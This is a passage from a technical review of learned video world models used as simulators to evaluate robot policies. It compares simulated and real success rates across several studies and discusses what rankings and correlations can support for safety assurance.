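Replaying fixed actions is also easier for a simulator than a live test. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) explains that a live policy chooses each action from the generated frames, so different simulators can lead it to take different actions. If a video wrongly shows the fruit in the gripper, the policy will continue the task instead of trying to grasp it again. So a detection rate measured on replays may not hold in live tests, and checking it requires paired live runs in simulation and in reality.

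### Checking simulated success against real success

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared OpenVLA's success rates in a learned simulator with its success rates in LIBERO, a conventional simulator that stood in for the real world. The learned simulator's training data included some of OpenVLA's runs in LIBERO. They tested OpenVLA unmodified and with increasing amounts of random noise added to its actions. The first row of the table averages their results over four groups of tasks.

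| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| With noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The learned simulator underestimated the success rate of the familiar original policy and greatly overestimated those of the noisy policies. It ranked the three noisy policies correctly, as Quevedo and colleagues emphasise, but it scored the least noisy one at 50% and the original at 42%, when their real success rates were 9% and 67%. The simulated scores are too imprecise to show that the noisy policy reliably scored higher. Even so, an engineer relying on this simulator would have missed a near-total failure caused by a small change in the actions, which is an error to expect from the action-coverage gap.

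In *WorldGym*, a later version of the work, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues compared simulated success rates with those of real robots and found a high correlation. Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the published version, gives figures for three policies, each of which made ten real attempts at each of 17 tasks:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
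| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The average gap is 3.3 percentage points, much smaller than in the LIBERO test, and the correlation across individual tasks is 0.78. The ranking also matches, but the real difference between RT-1-X and Octo is 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 4, so the ranking is clear evidence only that the simulator correctly placed OpenVLA first of the three.

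Other groups report even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, 2026) reports 0.989, and Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.95 for eight policies, based on 1,450 simulated runs. With only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.95 is roughly 0.74 to 0.99.

### What a ranking can support

A simulated ranking of policies that matches reality is useful during development. If a team has 20 versions of a policy and time to test three on hardware, it can use the simulator to choose the three. The simulator needs only a starting image, so engineers can also easily try unfamiliar scenes or instructions. A simulated failure is a useful lead even when the simulator is unreliable, because engineers can check it with a few real trials or in a conventional simulator. These uses spare people and equipment many dangerous runs, and a wrong answer mainly wastes time, as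 long as real tests follow.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still understate how often they fail, so a correct ranking does not support a claim that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of runs. Suppose a simulator reproduces only one in ten of every policy's failures. Policies that fail 20% and 10% of the time would appear to fail 2% and 1% of the time. The ranking would be right, and the correlation between simulated and real failure rates would be exactly 1. Among the three noisy versions of OpenVLA, the correlation was 0.96 while the simulated success rate was up to 41 points too high. A safety claim depends on the failure rate, so L4 should require a bound on the error in that rate as well as a correlation.

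A simulator that ranks familiar policies well may not rank a new one correctly either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that this can happen when the simulator was tuned on familiar versions of a policy and the new controller reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. The risk is greatest if engineers train the new controller inside the simulator that will later test it, because training, like planning, favours actions that score well because of the model's errors.

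### What assurance bodies ask for

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended setting. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), written for the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, argues that this requires more from a world model than prediction. The developer also has to state the assumptions behind a safety claim, its uncertainty, the limits within which it holds, and the causes that could make the system unsafe.

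Existing standards cover part of this. Oefinger and colleagues cite international standards for road vehicles that require developers to declare operating limits and to treat conditions outside them as a source of risk. But they found no established procedure for approving a generative simulator. The most recent standards-body publication they found on the subject, a 2024 IEEE white paper, mentions world models as an emerging technology but gives no criteria for accepting their results.

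Zou's requirement about causes affects data collection most directly. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision, but an engineer needs to know how the risk changes when only visibility gets worse. Careful drivers slow down in fog, so their recordings contain few examples of a car that keeps its speed. A simulator trained on those recordings has little basis for predicting how often a policy that fails to slow down would crash. To find out, the engineer needs data from a closed test track or a conventional simulator, where speed and visibility can vary independently.
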